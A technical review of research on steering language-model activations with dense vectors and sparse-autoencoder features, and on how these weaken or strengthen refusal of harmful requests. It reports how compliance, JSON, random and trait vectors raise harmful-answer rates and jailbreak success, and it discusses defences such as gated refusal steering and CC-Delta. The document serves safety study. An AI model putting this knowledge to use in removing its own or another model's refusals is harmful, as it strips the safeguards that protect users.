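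Both vectors worked as intended. On Gemma 7B, for example, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless prompts from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%. The team then gave the models 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, in their original wording. Both vectors increased the share of harmful answers on all three models. The compliance vector raised it from 2% to 38.5% on Llama 3 8B, and the JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% on Llama 2 7B. According to the abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Steering Externalities*, vectors for truthfulness and reasoning also weakened the models' safety.

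The compliance vector's label is accurate, since the model did comply more, but it doesn't indicate that the model also complied more with harmful requests, which were absent from the data used to build the vector. The JSON vector shows more clearly that a label may not predict the effect on safety, because nothing about a data format suggests that the model will answer more harmful questions.

Xiong and colleagues trace both results to the start of the answer. The first few tokens of a chat model's answer often determine whether it refuses, because the model tends to continue as it began. They measured how much steering changed the probabilities of each token in 125 harmful answers written by another model. The change was largest for the first few tokens, especially on the harmful prompts, and then levelled off quickly. This would explain the effect of the JSON vector. A JSON answer usually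 starts with a bracket, so a vector that makes the bracket more likely leaves less probability for "Sorry".

The measure shows how much the probabilities changed but not whether they moved away from refusal. To judge the direction, the team relies partly on sample answers and partly on plots of the model's internal activity. In a plot for one late layer, a line separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Steering with the compliance vector moved 60.8% of the harmful prompts across the line, and steering with the JSON vector moved 58.2%. These figures call for caution because the plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two, which distorts distances. The two shares are almost equal, but the compliance vector produced the largest increases in harmful answers.

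Size alone seems unlikely to explain the JSON result. On each token, the team moved the activity along the JSON direction to its average level for prompts that ask for JSON, rather than adding a fixed dose, so the model was in a fairly normal state along that direction. In a preliminary test, they also built a compliance vector from a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts, and it weakened safety less while remaining useful. This suggests the vector's direction also matters, although the main comparisons are between steered and unsteered models and include no random vector.

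### Why only some requests get through

A vector can shift every harmful request by the same amount and still change the model's answer to only a few of them. Xiong and colleagues describe a simple model in which the answer depends on a harmfulness score, w · h, where w is a fixed direction. Steering with αv changes the score to

w · h + α(w · v)

Suppose the model refuses when the score is above zero and the vector lowers every score by 1. A request with a score of 0.5 drops to −0.5, and the model answers it. A request with a score of 2 drops to 1, and the model still refuses. The vector shifts both scores in the same direction, and the outcomes differ because the first score started closer to the threshold. The real model is nonlinear, so the shift may also vary between prompts.

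The threshold model would also explain why steering does more damage when combined with a jailbreak. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that steering usually changed the rate of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points for direct harmful requests, but some vectors raised it by more than 30 points with simple jailbreak prompts. A jailbreak may bring a request close enough to the threshold that a little steering moves it across.

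### What random directions do

Steering a model in a random direction can also make it less safe. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered several families of models in random directions, and the probability of harmful compliance rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Steering with SAE features that have harmless labels had a comparable effect, making models comply with some harmful requests but not others.

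These numbers allow only a rough comparison with other studies, because the models, prompts and doses differ. The rise to 11.5% with the JSON vector falls within the range for random directions, while the rise to 38.5% with the compliance vector is far outside it. If strengthening a harmless feature raises harmful compliance by a few percentage points, the fragility of the model's refusals may explain the rise without any hidden dangerous meaning in the feature.

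In the Qwen3 experiments, a random feature removed almost all refusals of unsafe prompts. *The Rogue Scalpel* measured harmful compliance instead, and random steering raised it to 13% at most. The experiments used different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a model that has stopped refusing may often be writing nonsense. A useful control therefore records refusals, harmful answers and broken answers separately.

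It should also include more than one random direction, since the range from 1% to 13% is wide. A random vector isn't quite the same as a random SAE feature, either. The feature's decoder direction comes from activity the model produces, so later layers may respond to it more strongly than to an arbitrary vector of the same length. If a "poetry" feature weakens refusals more than random vectors do, the next comparison should be with other unrelated features.

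### Trait vectors and the refusal direction

Researchers have also steered models towards character traits and found that a trait's name was a poor guide to its effect on safety. Li and colleagues tested vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and self-awareness on six open models. They built each vector from multiple-choice questions by subtracting the model's activity on answers that lack the trait from its activity on answers that show it.

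Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally increased harmful answers, as one might expect of a more agreeable model. Other results were less predictable. Steering Qwen2.5-14B towards self-awareness raised the share of harmful requests it answered harmfully from 4% to 42%. Steering towards coordination with other AI systems made models more resistant to jailbreaks, as did steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights. Few people would have labelled that last feature "safe", and it also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

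Li and colleagues looked for an explanation in the refusal direction, which is the average activity on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. They cite earlier work by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), who found that adding this direction makes a model refuse and removing it makes the model comply. For each trait vector, they measured the cosine with the refusal direction and compared it with a slope:

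slope = (ASR(1.5) − ASR(−1.5)) / 3

The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and the slope is how ASR changes between doses of −1.5 and 1.5. With one type of jailbreak prompt, the correlation between this slope and the vector's cosine with the refusal direction was between −0.92 and −0.95 on five of the six models. Vectors that point partly along the refusal direction made these models safer, and vectors that point partly against it made them less safe. On the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation was 0.15.

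They conclude that the effect on safety is geometric and not semantic, but the refusal direction has a meaning too. The finding can also be read to mean that each vector combines several traits but is named after only one of them. For example, a vector for self-awareness may also contain "less refusal" because the answers used to build it differ in both respects.

Despite the correlations, overlap with refusal may not account for the whole effect. When the researchers removed the refusal component from each vector before steering, the average change in attack success shrank by only about 15–25% on the five larger models. The researchers suggest that refusal may involve several directions, or that later layers may restore the removed component.

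How the team calculated the slope may be another reason for the difference. Suppose the attack success rate is 10% without steering and 20% at doses of both 1.5 and −1.5, because steering in either direction damages the model. The slope is then zero, although the rate rose by 10 points at both doses. The correlation therefore leaves out damage that is the same for positive and negative doses, while the average change, which the team used to judge the removal, includes it.

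Li and one of his co-authors tried to find a better direction to remove. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, studied vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility, which means willingness to accept correction from people and sounds like a protective trait. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering with any of the three vectors, including corrigibility, made jailbreak attacks more successful. To correct a vector v, they used

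v* = v − (r · v) r

where r is a direction of length 1. If v = (3, −1) and r = (0, 1), the corrected vector is (3, 0). Instead of choosing r in advance, they learned it by optimisation. They looked for the r that best restored refusals of harmful prompts, while keeping the model's output close to what the original vector produced on prompts about the trait and avoiding extra refusals of harmless prompts. The table shows the average attack success rate on each model.

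| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction from the vectors worked much better than removing the refusal direction, and Li and Kasneci report that the vectors largely kept their intended effect on the traits. This is evidence against the vectors' size being the main cause of the damage, since a small change of direction would not help much if any disturbance of that strength made the model unsafe. Their general method also restores the corrected vector to its original length, although their formula for removing a single direction omits this step.

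They interpret the result as evidence that the part of a vector that weakens safety is separate from the part that produces the trait. The results for the two Qwen models complicate this interpretation, because the corrected vectors made those models harder to attack than they were without steering. If the method had only removed a harmful part, attack success should have returned to roughly its original level. The optimisation favours any increase in refusals of harmful prompts, even beyond the original refusal rate, so it may have found vectors that promote refusal and offset damage that is still there.

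## How much do effects vary between prompts, and what must a causal claim state?

A refusal rate or an attack success rate is an average over many prompts. Steering can improve the average while making the model less safe on some prompts, so it matters how much the effect varies and which prompts went into the average.

### Average and conditional effects

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment by comparing two outcomes for the same person or thing, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The difference Y(1) − Y(0) is the individual effect. The average effect is the mean of the individual effects over a whole population. The conditional effect is the mean over those members that share some property x:

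τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) apply this definition to texts written by models steered with SAE features, which researchers could then show to readers. Nobody can observe the effect on an individual reader, because someone who has read one version can't respond to the other as if for the first time. The team therefore needs extra assumptions, such as that people who read different versions are otherwise comparable after accounting for x.

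Studying the language model itself is easier because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without steering and compare the results. If the outcome is a log-odds, which the model computes exactly, the difference is the individual effect for that prompt. But this is the effect of the added vector, and not necessarily of the concept in its label. Feldman and colleagues caution that steering is rarely "surgical", since it probably also changes correlated properties of the text.

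In the toy model with one feature and one context, raising the feature from 0 to 1 changed the risk by −1 when c = 0 and by +1 when c = 1. These are two conditional effects. If a share q of the test prompts has c = 1, the average effect is

(1 − q)(−1) + q(+1) = 2q − 1

If 10% of the prompts have c = 1, the average effect is −0.8, and a researcher would label the feature "safe". If 90% do, the average is +0.8 and the label would be "risky", even though the model and the feature are the same. A developer who tests on ordinary customer questions and a colleague who tests on attempted attacks could therefore reach opposite verdicts, each correct for their own prompts. If only 1% of the prompts have c = 1, the average is −0.98, almost the same as for a feature that lowers the risk in every prompt.

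### Steering vectors that push some inputs the wrong way

The clearest measurements of individual effects come from dense steering vectors, such as those for compliance and JSON. A dense vector may combine many SAE features, unlike the decoder direction of a single feature. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested such vectors in two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, on 40 datasets, each about one trait or behaviour.

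Every question in these datasets has two possible answers, and one of them shows the trait. The team built one vector for each dataset, by the same subtraction that Li and colleagues later used for character traits. They added this vector to the last token of new questions from the same dataset, at seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5. Their outcome was

m = logit(answer with the trait) − logit(other answer)

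They fitted a straight line to m across the doses and called its slope the steerability. A positive slope means the vector works as intended. A negative slope, which they called anti-steerability, means a larger dose makes the model favour the wrong answer.

The slopes varied widely in every dataset, and some questions in each had a negative slope. In several datasets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable. In some, the slopes formed two clusters, one of them below zero, so the average described neither cluster well.

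The vectors also affected the choice between particular answer words, which partly explains the variation. The team had shuffled the answers so that the one with the trait was equally often "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No". Even so, some vectors worked better when the answer with the trait was a particular word, such as "Yes". Suppose a vector adds 0.5 to the logit of whichever answer shows the trait and 1 to the logit of "Yes". Then m rises by 1.5 when "Yes" shows the trait and falls by 0.5 when "No" does. The vector's two effects are fixed, but the change in m reverses sign because "Yes" means different things in the two questions. This is closer to polysemanticity than to one meaning with several uses. Such biases accounted for much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

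Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Vectors that had worked well on the original prompts usually still worked, although steering was weaker on average. The rank correlation between old and new steerability was 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen. These correlations compare whole datasets, so they can't show whether steering reversed on the same questions each time. Vectors tended to carry over better between prompts in which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is inconvenient for developers, who usually steer a model towards something it does not already do.

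All of these results come from multiple-choice questions and two older models. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) starts from this unreliability and looks for its causes in the model's activity patterns.

### The same direction later in a conversation

What was said earlier in a conversation is part of the prompt context and can change what a direction represents. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) studies directions that track properties such as whether a statement is factual or ethical. Information that the model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can later move to the non-factual side of the same direction, and vice versa. Information relevant to the conversation may switch sides, while generic information mostly stays where it was.

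Suppose r is the direction for "factual" and a readout classifies a statement as factual when r · h is positive. If r · h is 2 at the start of a conversation and −1 at the end, the readout's classification changes even though the statement has not. A test with general-knowledge questions might miss this problem because the representation of generic information is more stable.

The study also found that steering along a direction can have "dramatically different effects" at different points in a conversation. That could mean a larger, smaller or opposite effect, and only an opposite effect would be a sign reversal. The finding concerns directions chosen because they correlate with a property, not single SAE features. But an SAE feature's decoder direction is also fixed, like r, so the effect of a feature labelled "factual" or "safe" could vary in the same way. An effect measured in the first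 message of a chat may therefore not hold in the twentieth.

### Can researchers predict a feature's side effects?

Measuring a feature's effect in every kind of prompt takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict which features behave consistently. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested whether easily computed statistics about a feature can do this. The study covered 300 single SAE features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan added each feature's decoder direction, at a dose of 1.0, to the last token of short Wikipedia passages. Some passages activated the feature strongly, some activated it barely or not at all, and others were chosen at random.

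Let Δᵢ be the list of changes in every token's logit on passage i, and let Δ̄ be the average of these lists over all the passages. Duan defines two kinds of stability:

signed stability = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)

absolute stability = average of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

Suppose a feature has the same effect on four passages and exactly the opposite effect on a fifth. The average effect points the same way as the majority, so its cosines with the five individual effects are 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1. Signed stability is 0.6, but absolute stability is 1 because it drops the sign of each cosine.

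Duan's other measure, collateral spread, is the number of features in a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the logits. A feature that changes 12 later features by more than this threshold and the logits by 3 scores 4. Without the division, features that do almost nothing would look the cleanest.

Duan predicted these scores from statistics that require no steering. They include how close the feature's decoder direction lies to those of its neighbours (which he calls crowding), which other features fire alongside it, and how strongly its direction promotes individual tokens by the direct path. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured scores for features he left out of the fitting, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The collateral column uses the count before division.

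| Model | Signed stability | Signed stability, from firing frequency alone | Collateral count | Collateral count, from firing frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.61 | −0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | −0.02 | 0.63 | 0.02 |

The predictions are useful but far from exact, and they don't give one rule that works for every model. Duan fitted a separate prediction for each model, and the most informative statistic differed. Crowding was the best predictor in GPT-2 small, the direct effect on logits best predicted collateral changes in Pythia and Llama, and the length of the encoder vector best predicted signed stability in Gemma.

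Duan then chose features that he predicted would be clean or messy and steered with them on new passages. In GPT-2 small, the "clean" features were better on both absolute stability and collateral spread. In Pythia they were significantly better only on stability, and in Llama only on collateral spread. In Gemma they had slightly less collateral spread than the "messy" features but also lower absolute stability (0.174 against 0.214), though the difference in stability was not significant. When Duan replaced the Llama SAE with one four times as large, the full set of statistics no longer picked out features that were significantly better on either measure.

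Because this test used absolute stability, a feature could count as clean and still push the logits the opposite way in a minority of passages. The signed and absolute scores can differ only if some cosines are negative, so comparing them gives a rough check for such reversals. In GPT-2 small and Pythia, the two scores were the same to three decimal places, so almost no passages went against the average. In Gemma, signed stability was 0.096 for the "clean" features and 0.077 for the "messy" ones, well below the absolute scores. If all the cosines were the same size, these gaps would mean that 22% and 32% of the passages went against the average.

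That estimate is weak evidence about safety. The cosines were so small that most of each effect in Gemma was at right angles to the average effect, so the effects differed between passages in many ways besides sign. Even unrelated effects of equal size would give a signed score of about 0.06 on the 256 passages Duan used, because the average includes each effect. At a dose of 1.0, steering barely changed next-token probabilities, and Duan did not test a behaviour such as refusal.

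### Layer and dose

Other experiments with single features show that the choice of layer and dose can easily change the result. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated some of Anthropic's steering experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs for all 32 layers. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the model's behaviour chaotic, and in late layers to have little influence on the text.

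Feldman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they scored how steadily the model's activity moved along a feature's direction as they raised the dose. In Gemma 2 9B, features in the middle layer scored 1.71 on average, against 0.44 in the early layer and 0.92 in the late one. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 1.47 in the middle, 0.81 early and 0.80 late. A high score means that raising the dose reliably increases activity along the direction. The score does not measure whether behaviour changes in a way that matches the label.

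Ronge and colleagues also found that a small change in dose can change the topic. They steered with a feature labelled "references to the effects of coffee on health" and asked the model to continue "My favorite drink is". Without steering, the model named a margarita. At a dose of 5 it named coffee, at 6 hot tea, and at 8 the grammar began to break down. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a dose of 1, and to tennis only at a dose of 2. Someone who tried only a dose of 1 might have concluded the label was wrong.

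These examples are vivid but weak as measurements. The team compared single continuations, sampled with some randomness and a fixed random seed, so the change to soccer or tea could be due to chance. They present the cases as warnings and don't estimate how common such results are.

Their tests of context mostly cover when features activate. One feature, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", didn't activate on the word "coffee" alone but did activate after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". They also suppressed a feature labelled as exposure to hazards, and the model stopped using the word "exposure" in a sentence about photography. The label had missed this second meaning of the word, but suppressing the feature had the same effect in both meanings. Three features in different layers all had the label "references to coffee" yet affected the text differently, so a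 label doesn't identify which feature someone tested unless the layer is also given.

### Has anyone measured a sign reversal in one feature?

The results on dense vectors and single SAE features support different conclusions about reversals.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Dense steering vectors | The sign of the effect on a trait, between questions |
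| *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* | Dense directions | The effect of steering, between points in a conversation |
| Duan | Single SAE features | The direction of the change in logits, between passages |
| Ronge and colleagues | Single SAE features | The topic of the text, between doses |

Tan and colleagues found sign reversals for dense vectors, although each slope summarises seven doses and some reversals come from the answer format. The evidence for single SAE features is more limited. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* found a few features whose effects pointed in opposite directions along one line, but those effects came from ablating the features and covered the whole vocabulary.

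The closest example for a safety behaviour comes from He and colleagues, who steered Qwen3-4B with a random SAE feature. The same steering made the model refuse far fewer unsafe prompts but more everyday instructions. However, the increase was only a few percentage points, and the researchers identified refusals only by set phrases. None of these experiments clearly shows one labelled feature, at one steering strength, making a safety behaviour rarer in one kind of prompt and more common in another. Sign reversal is still plausible for SAE features, because there is good evidence that it can happen with dense vectors.

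### How many prompts does a test need?

The lack of a clear case could also mean that the tests were too small to find one. If steering has the opposite effect in 1% of prompts, the probability that n random prompts include none of them is 0.99ⁿ. This is 82% for 20 prompts. A researcher needs 299 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one.

Even if all 20 random prompts show the expected effect, the effect could still reverse in as many as 14% of prompts, since a test of this size would miss a share that large about one time in twenty. If the effect reverses in only 0.1% of prompts, a test needs 2,995 random prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one reversal.

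These numbers assume that the prompts are independent and come from the same population as the ones the model will face. Three hundred rewordings of one request provide little more information than the request itself. People who write jailbreaks don't choose prompts at random, so a reversal that occurs in 1% of ordinary prompts could occur in most of the prompts written by an attacker who has learned what triggers it.

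A test can include a prompt where the effect reverses and still miss the reversal if the outcome is noisy. Suppose steering raises the probability of a harmful answer to one prompt from 10% to 20%. One answer with steering and one without will usually both be harmless. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs about 200 answers with steering and 200 without. Measuring log-odds avoids this noise, but it covers only the tokens the researcher chose to compare.

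Researchers can find reversals more efficiently by deciding in advance which contexts might matter and sampling each one separately. In the toy model, 20 prompts with c = 1 would reveal the reversal, even if such prompts are only 1% of ordinary use. But testing many kinds of prompt raises the chance of false alarms. If steering has no effect and a researcher tests 20 kinds of prompt at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant effect. An apparent reversal therefore needs a second test on fresh prompts.

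### Sufficiency and necessity

Steering and ablation also test different causal claims. Adding a feature tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour that was absent. Ablating the feature tests whether it is necessary, meaning that the behaviour disappears without it.

Suppose a model refuses whenever feature A or feature B is active. Adding A to a prompt with neither feature produces a refusal, so A is sufficient. Ablating A from a prompt where B is also active does not stop the refusal, so A is not necessary there. Suppose instead that the model refuses only when both features are active. Ablating A then ends the refusal, but adding A without B does nothing. A researcher might call A a "refusal feature" in either model, although strengthening A alone would cause a refusal only in the first.

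Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, measured both properties in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a readout to predict from SAE features how two words are related, for example as opposites. For each relation, they took the 256 features with the largest weights in the readout. They added these features to pairs of unrelated words and ablated them from pairs that had the relation. The table shows how the readout's classifications changed at the layer with the largest effect.

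| Relation of the second word to the first | Gain in unrelated pairs read as having the relation | Related pairs that lost the correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning (happy, joyful) | 66 points | 24% |
| Opposite meaning (happy, sad) | 79 points | 62% |
| More general (dog, animal) | 69 points | 35% |
| More specific (dog, beagle) | 75 points | 41% |

Adding the features for "more general" was much more effective at creating that reading than removing them was at destroying it. Diera and Scherp take this to mean that other features carry the same information. The two columns aren't fully comparable, however, because a pair can lose the correct reading only if the readout had it right before the removal. Random sets of features had less than a tenth of the effect. But some of the effect is built into the method, because the team chose the features that the readout weighted most heavily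 and then used the same readout to judge the result. They did not test whether the interventions changed what the model writes, and they limit their causal claims accordingly.

The balance also depended on the prompt's wording. When the researchers put the words in a new sentence, the average gain from adding features across the four relations fell from 72 to 48 points, while the average loss from ablating them rose from 40% to 56%. Had they tested only sufficiency, they would have concluded that the new sentence weakened the features' influence, rather than strengthening it as a test of necessity alone would have suggested.

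Whether a feature is sufficient or necessary for refusal matters for monitoring as well as steering. If it is sufficient but not necessary, strengthening it may make the model refuse more, but the model may still refuse when the feature is inactive. If it is necessary but not sufficient, suppressing it could remove a safeguard even though strengthening it had shown no benefit.

### What a causal claim must name

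"This feature makes the model safer" leaves out most of what another researcher would need to check the claim. A complete version names the following:

- The model, including whether it has had chat training. Duan's best predictors changed from one model to the next.
- The SAE and its size, because another SAE may divide the same activity differently. A feature number has no meaning outside the SAE it belongs to.
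- The layer and the tokens at which the researcher intervened. Tan and colleagues changed only the last token of the question, whereas Templeton and colleagues clamped features on every token.
- The dose and its unit. Templeton and colleagues used multiples of a feature's largest activation, O'Brien and colleagues set the activation directly, and Feldman and colleagues scaled the dose to the length of the residual stream vector. A dose of 10 would mean something different in each case.
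- The prompts, with their number, their kinds and the share of each kind. The average effect can change sign with the mix, and results from single questions may not hold late in a conversation.
- The outcome, because refusals, harmful answers, logits and a readout's verdict can move separately.
- The controls, such as random directions and unrelated features, which show how much of the effect any push of that size would have produced.
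- Whether the test was of sufficiency or necessity, since neither implies the other.

In their work on Phi-3 Mini, O'Brien and colleagues report most of what a causal claim needs, including separate refusal rates for safe and unsafe prompts. Both rates rose when they clamped their refusal feature, so the result is a claim that clamping the feature is sufficient to increase refusals on both kinds of prompt. To find out whether the model normally relies on the feature to refuse, they would have had to ablate it on prompts that the model already refuses.

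## Does it help to change a feature only in some prompts?

If strengthening a feature lowers risk in some prompts and raises it in others, an engineer could try to strengthen it only where it helps. Researchers call this conditional steering. A detector computes a score from the model's activity as it reads the prompt, and the software adds the feature's direction only if the score crosses a threshold. The detector and threshold together are called a gate.

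### Conditional activation steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced the method because steering towards refusal also makes models refuse harmless requests. Their rule is

h′ = h + f(s) α v

Here v is a dense refusal vector, and f(s) is 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed. The score s measures how closely the model's activity lines up with a "condition vector" k, which stands for a kind of prompt:

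s = |h · k| / (‖h‖ ‖k‖)

For example, if h = (3, 4) and k = (1, 0), the score is 3/5 = 0.6, so a gate with a threshold of 0.5 would open. In practice, the team adds one more nonlinear step to the score.

In Hermes 2 Pro, one of the seven chat models they tested, the gate for harmful requests works like this:

1. The model reads the prompt, and the software computes s at layer 7.
2. The gate opens if s is below 0.048.
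3. If the gate is open, the software adds refusal vectors at layer 15 and at layers 17 to 24, for every token of the answer.

The software checks the score only once, before the model starts to write, so the gate can't close again if the answer changes course.

To build the condition vector, the team paired 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with random harmless instructions and found the direction that best separates the two groups. An automatic search then chose the layer, the threshold, and whether the gate opens above or below it. The table shows refusal rates for three of the models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones.

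| Model and prompts | Unsteered | Always steered | Steered through the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B, harmful | 45.8% | 100% | 90.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B, harmless | 0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| Hermes 2 Pro, harmful | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% |
| Hermes 2 Pro, harmless | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Zephyr Beta, harmful | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% |
| Zephyr Beta, harmless | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |

The gate kept most of the gain on harmful prompts and removed nearly all of the over-refusal. If the refusal vector works equally well wherever the gate applies it, the figures for Hermes 2 Pro imply that the gate applied it to about 81% of the harmful prompts and 1.5% of the harmless ones.

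The test was fairly easy, though. The harmless prompts were everyday instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, and they came from a different collection than the harmful ones, so the detector may have partly relied on differences in style. The test also had no set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, like those in XSTest. A second experiment partly addresses these problems. The team had a language model rewrite the same basic instructions to be about sex, law, hate speech, crime or health, keeping the sentence structure similar, and the team could still make a model refuse only the categories it chose.

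The gate settings don't carry over between models. For harmful requests, the gate turns steering on below a threshold of 0.048 in Hermes 2 Pro but above 0.558 in Zephyr Beta, and Lee and colleagues warn that the results are highly sensitive to these settings. A causal claim about gated steering therefore has to specify the gate's layer, its threshold and whether steering applies above or below it, as well as the steering strength.

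### What a gate does to the average effect

The toy model with one feature and one context shows how much a gate can help. Steering changes the risk by −1 when c = 0 and by +1 when c = 1. Suppose the gate turns steering on in 95% of prompts with c = 0 and, by mistake, in 10% of prompts with c = 1.

| Share of prompts with c = 0 and c = 1 | Average effect without the gate | Average effect with the gate |
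|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 | −0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = −0.845 |
| 10% and 90% | −0.1 + 0.9 = +0.8 | −0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.10 = −0.005 |

The gate adds little with the first mix of prompts, because steering already helps in most of them. With the second mix, it prevents a large increase in risk, but the remaining benefit is so small that the developer might as well not steer at all.

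A gate can also make the average worse. If a share q of the prompts has c = 1, the average effect is −0.95(1 − q) + 0.10q with this gate and 2q − 1 without it. The gate gives the lower risk only if q is above about 5.3%. If q is 1%, the average is −0.94 with the gate and −0.98 without it, because the gate prevents steering on more prompts where it would have lowered risk than on prompts where it would have raised it. A developer might still prefer the gate because it cuts the share of prompts that steering makes riskier from 1% to 0.1%, although risk on those remaining prompts still rises by the full +1.

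### Using context to choose the features

Context can also help researchers decide which features to change. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, developed a defence called Context-Conditioned Delta Steering, or CC-Delta. It compares the same harmful request with and without the jailbreak text around it:

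1. For each feature, the researchers average the activation over the words of the request on its own, then over the same words inside the jailbreak prompt. They subtract the second average from the first.
2. They discard features that change in more than 95% of the pairs, because these probably track the format of the prompts.
3. They test whether each remaining feature tends to change in one consistent direction, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test and a correction for testing tens of thousands of features.
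4. They rank the features that pass by their median change divided by its standard deviation, and keep the top n.
5. While the model runs, they add each kept feature's average change, multiplied by a dose α, to its activation.

If a feature averages 5 on the request alone and 2 on the same words inside a jailbreak prompt, its change is 3, and a dose of 1 adds 3 to its activation. The amount is the same in every prompt, so the whole defence amounts to adding one fixed vector:

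v = α Σ Δᵢ dᵢ

where Δᵢ is the average change of feature i and the sum runs over the kept features. Despite its name, CC-Delta has no gate, and harmless prompts receive the same vector as harmful ones.

The team tested it on four chat models with twelve fixed types of jailbreak and a thirteenth that adapts to the model under attack. They chose the features using only five of the fixed types. They scored safety from 0 to 100 by how harmful the answers were, and usefulness as the average of exam performance, instruction-following and fluency. The table gives safety and then usefulness on the fixed types, at settings where none of the three usefulness measures falls by more than 10 points. The dense vector comes from a similar subtraction without an SAE. The written reminder is an instruction to behave responsibly, and the 10-point limit does not apply to it because its strength can't be adjusted.

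| Model | Undefended | CC-Delta | Dense vector | Written reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9, 74.2 | 63.3, 70.7 | 60.4, 70.5 | 60.1, 74.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2, 84.4 | 70.5, 80.5 | 70.1, 80.7 | 63.8, 84.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5, 84.2 | 74.1, 80.3 | 67.4, 84.2 | 77.3, 84.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3, 84.7 | 70.4, 79.5 | 57.3, 80.8 | 64.1, 85.1 |

CC-Delta was safer than the dense vector on every model, though only by 0.4 points on Gemma 2 9B. On Llama, the written reminder did better than CC-Delta on both measures. The comparison also included a dense method that steers at every layer and two methods that retrain the model. One of the retraining methods, latent adversarial training, beat CC-Delta on both measures on Qwen (79.5 and 83.1), but it used more training data. On Llama it reached almost perfect safety but cut usefulness to 35.9.

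With no limit on the loss of usefulness, CC-Delta scored about 99 for safety on all four models. But fluency fell to 20 or less out of 100, so many of these "safe" answers were probably unreadable. The results on the adaptive jailbreak are better evidence for the method. With the loss of usefulness limited to 25 points, CC-Delta raised Llama's safety from 17.3 to 66.7, while the dense vector raised it only to 18.3.

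When the team averaged over whole prompts instead of matching the words, Llama lost more usefulness for the same gain in safety. CC-Delta's main drawback was weaker instruction-following. Compliance with harmless requests that models tend to refuse fell more slowly as safety rose. These scores are all averages, so they don't show whether the vector made responses to some prompts less safe.

### Setting the dose for each prompt

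The simplest way to adapt steering to a prompt is a gate that turns it on or off. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes two earlier rules that vary the steering strength instead. One steers more strongly when the text scores low on a readout of the desired property. The other compares the model's next-token predictions with and without strong steering, and steers weakly if they barely differ. The method in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies selected activations instead of adding a fixed vector, so the size of the change depends on what the prompt has already activated.

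Other methods choose which tokens to steer. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) built a direction from several SAE features and fixed both the steering strength and the share of tokens that could be steered. One of its gates selects the tokens whose activity lies least along the desired direction. Another also keeps a running average, so it steers more after a long drift away from the target than after a single stray token. With the same share of tokens steered, these two gates changed behaviour more and harmed fluency less than the alternatives.

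*Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small network to pick one SAE feature to steer at each token, based on the model's activity at a single layer. *GAPS* (2026) chooses individual neurons at each step. It cut Gemma 3's toxic output from 6.52% to 0.48% and reduced capability by the same amount as the methods it was compared with.

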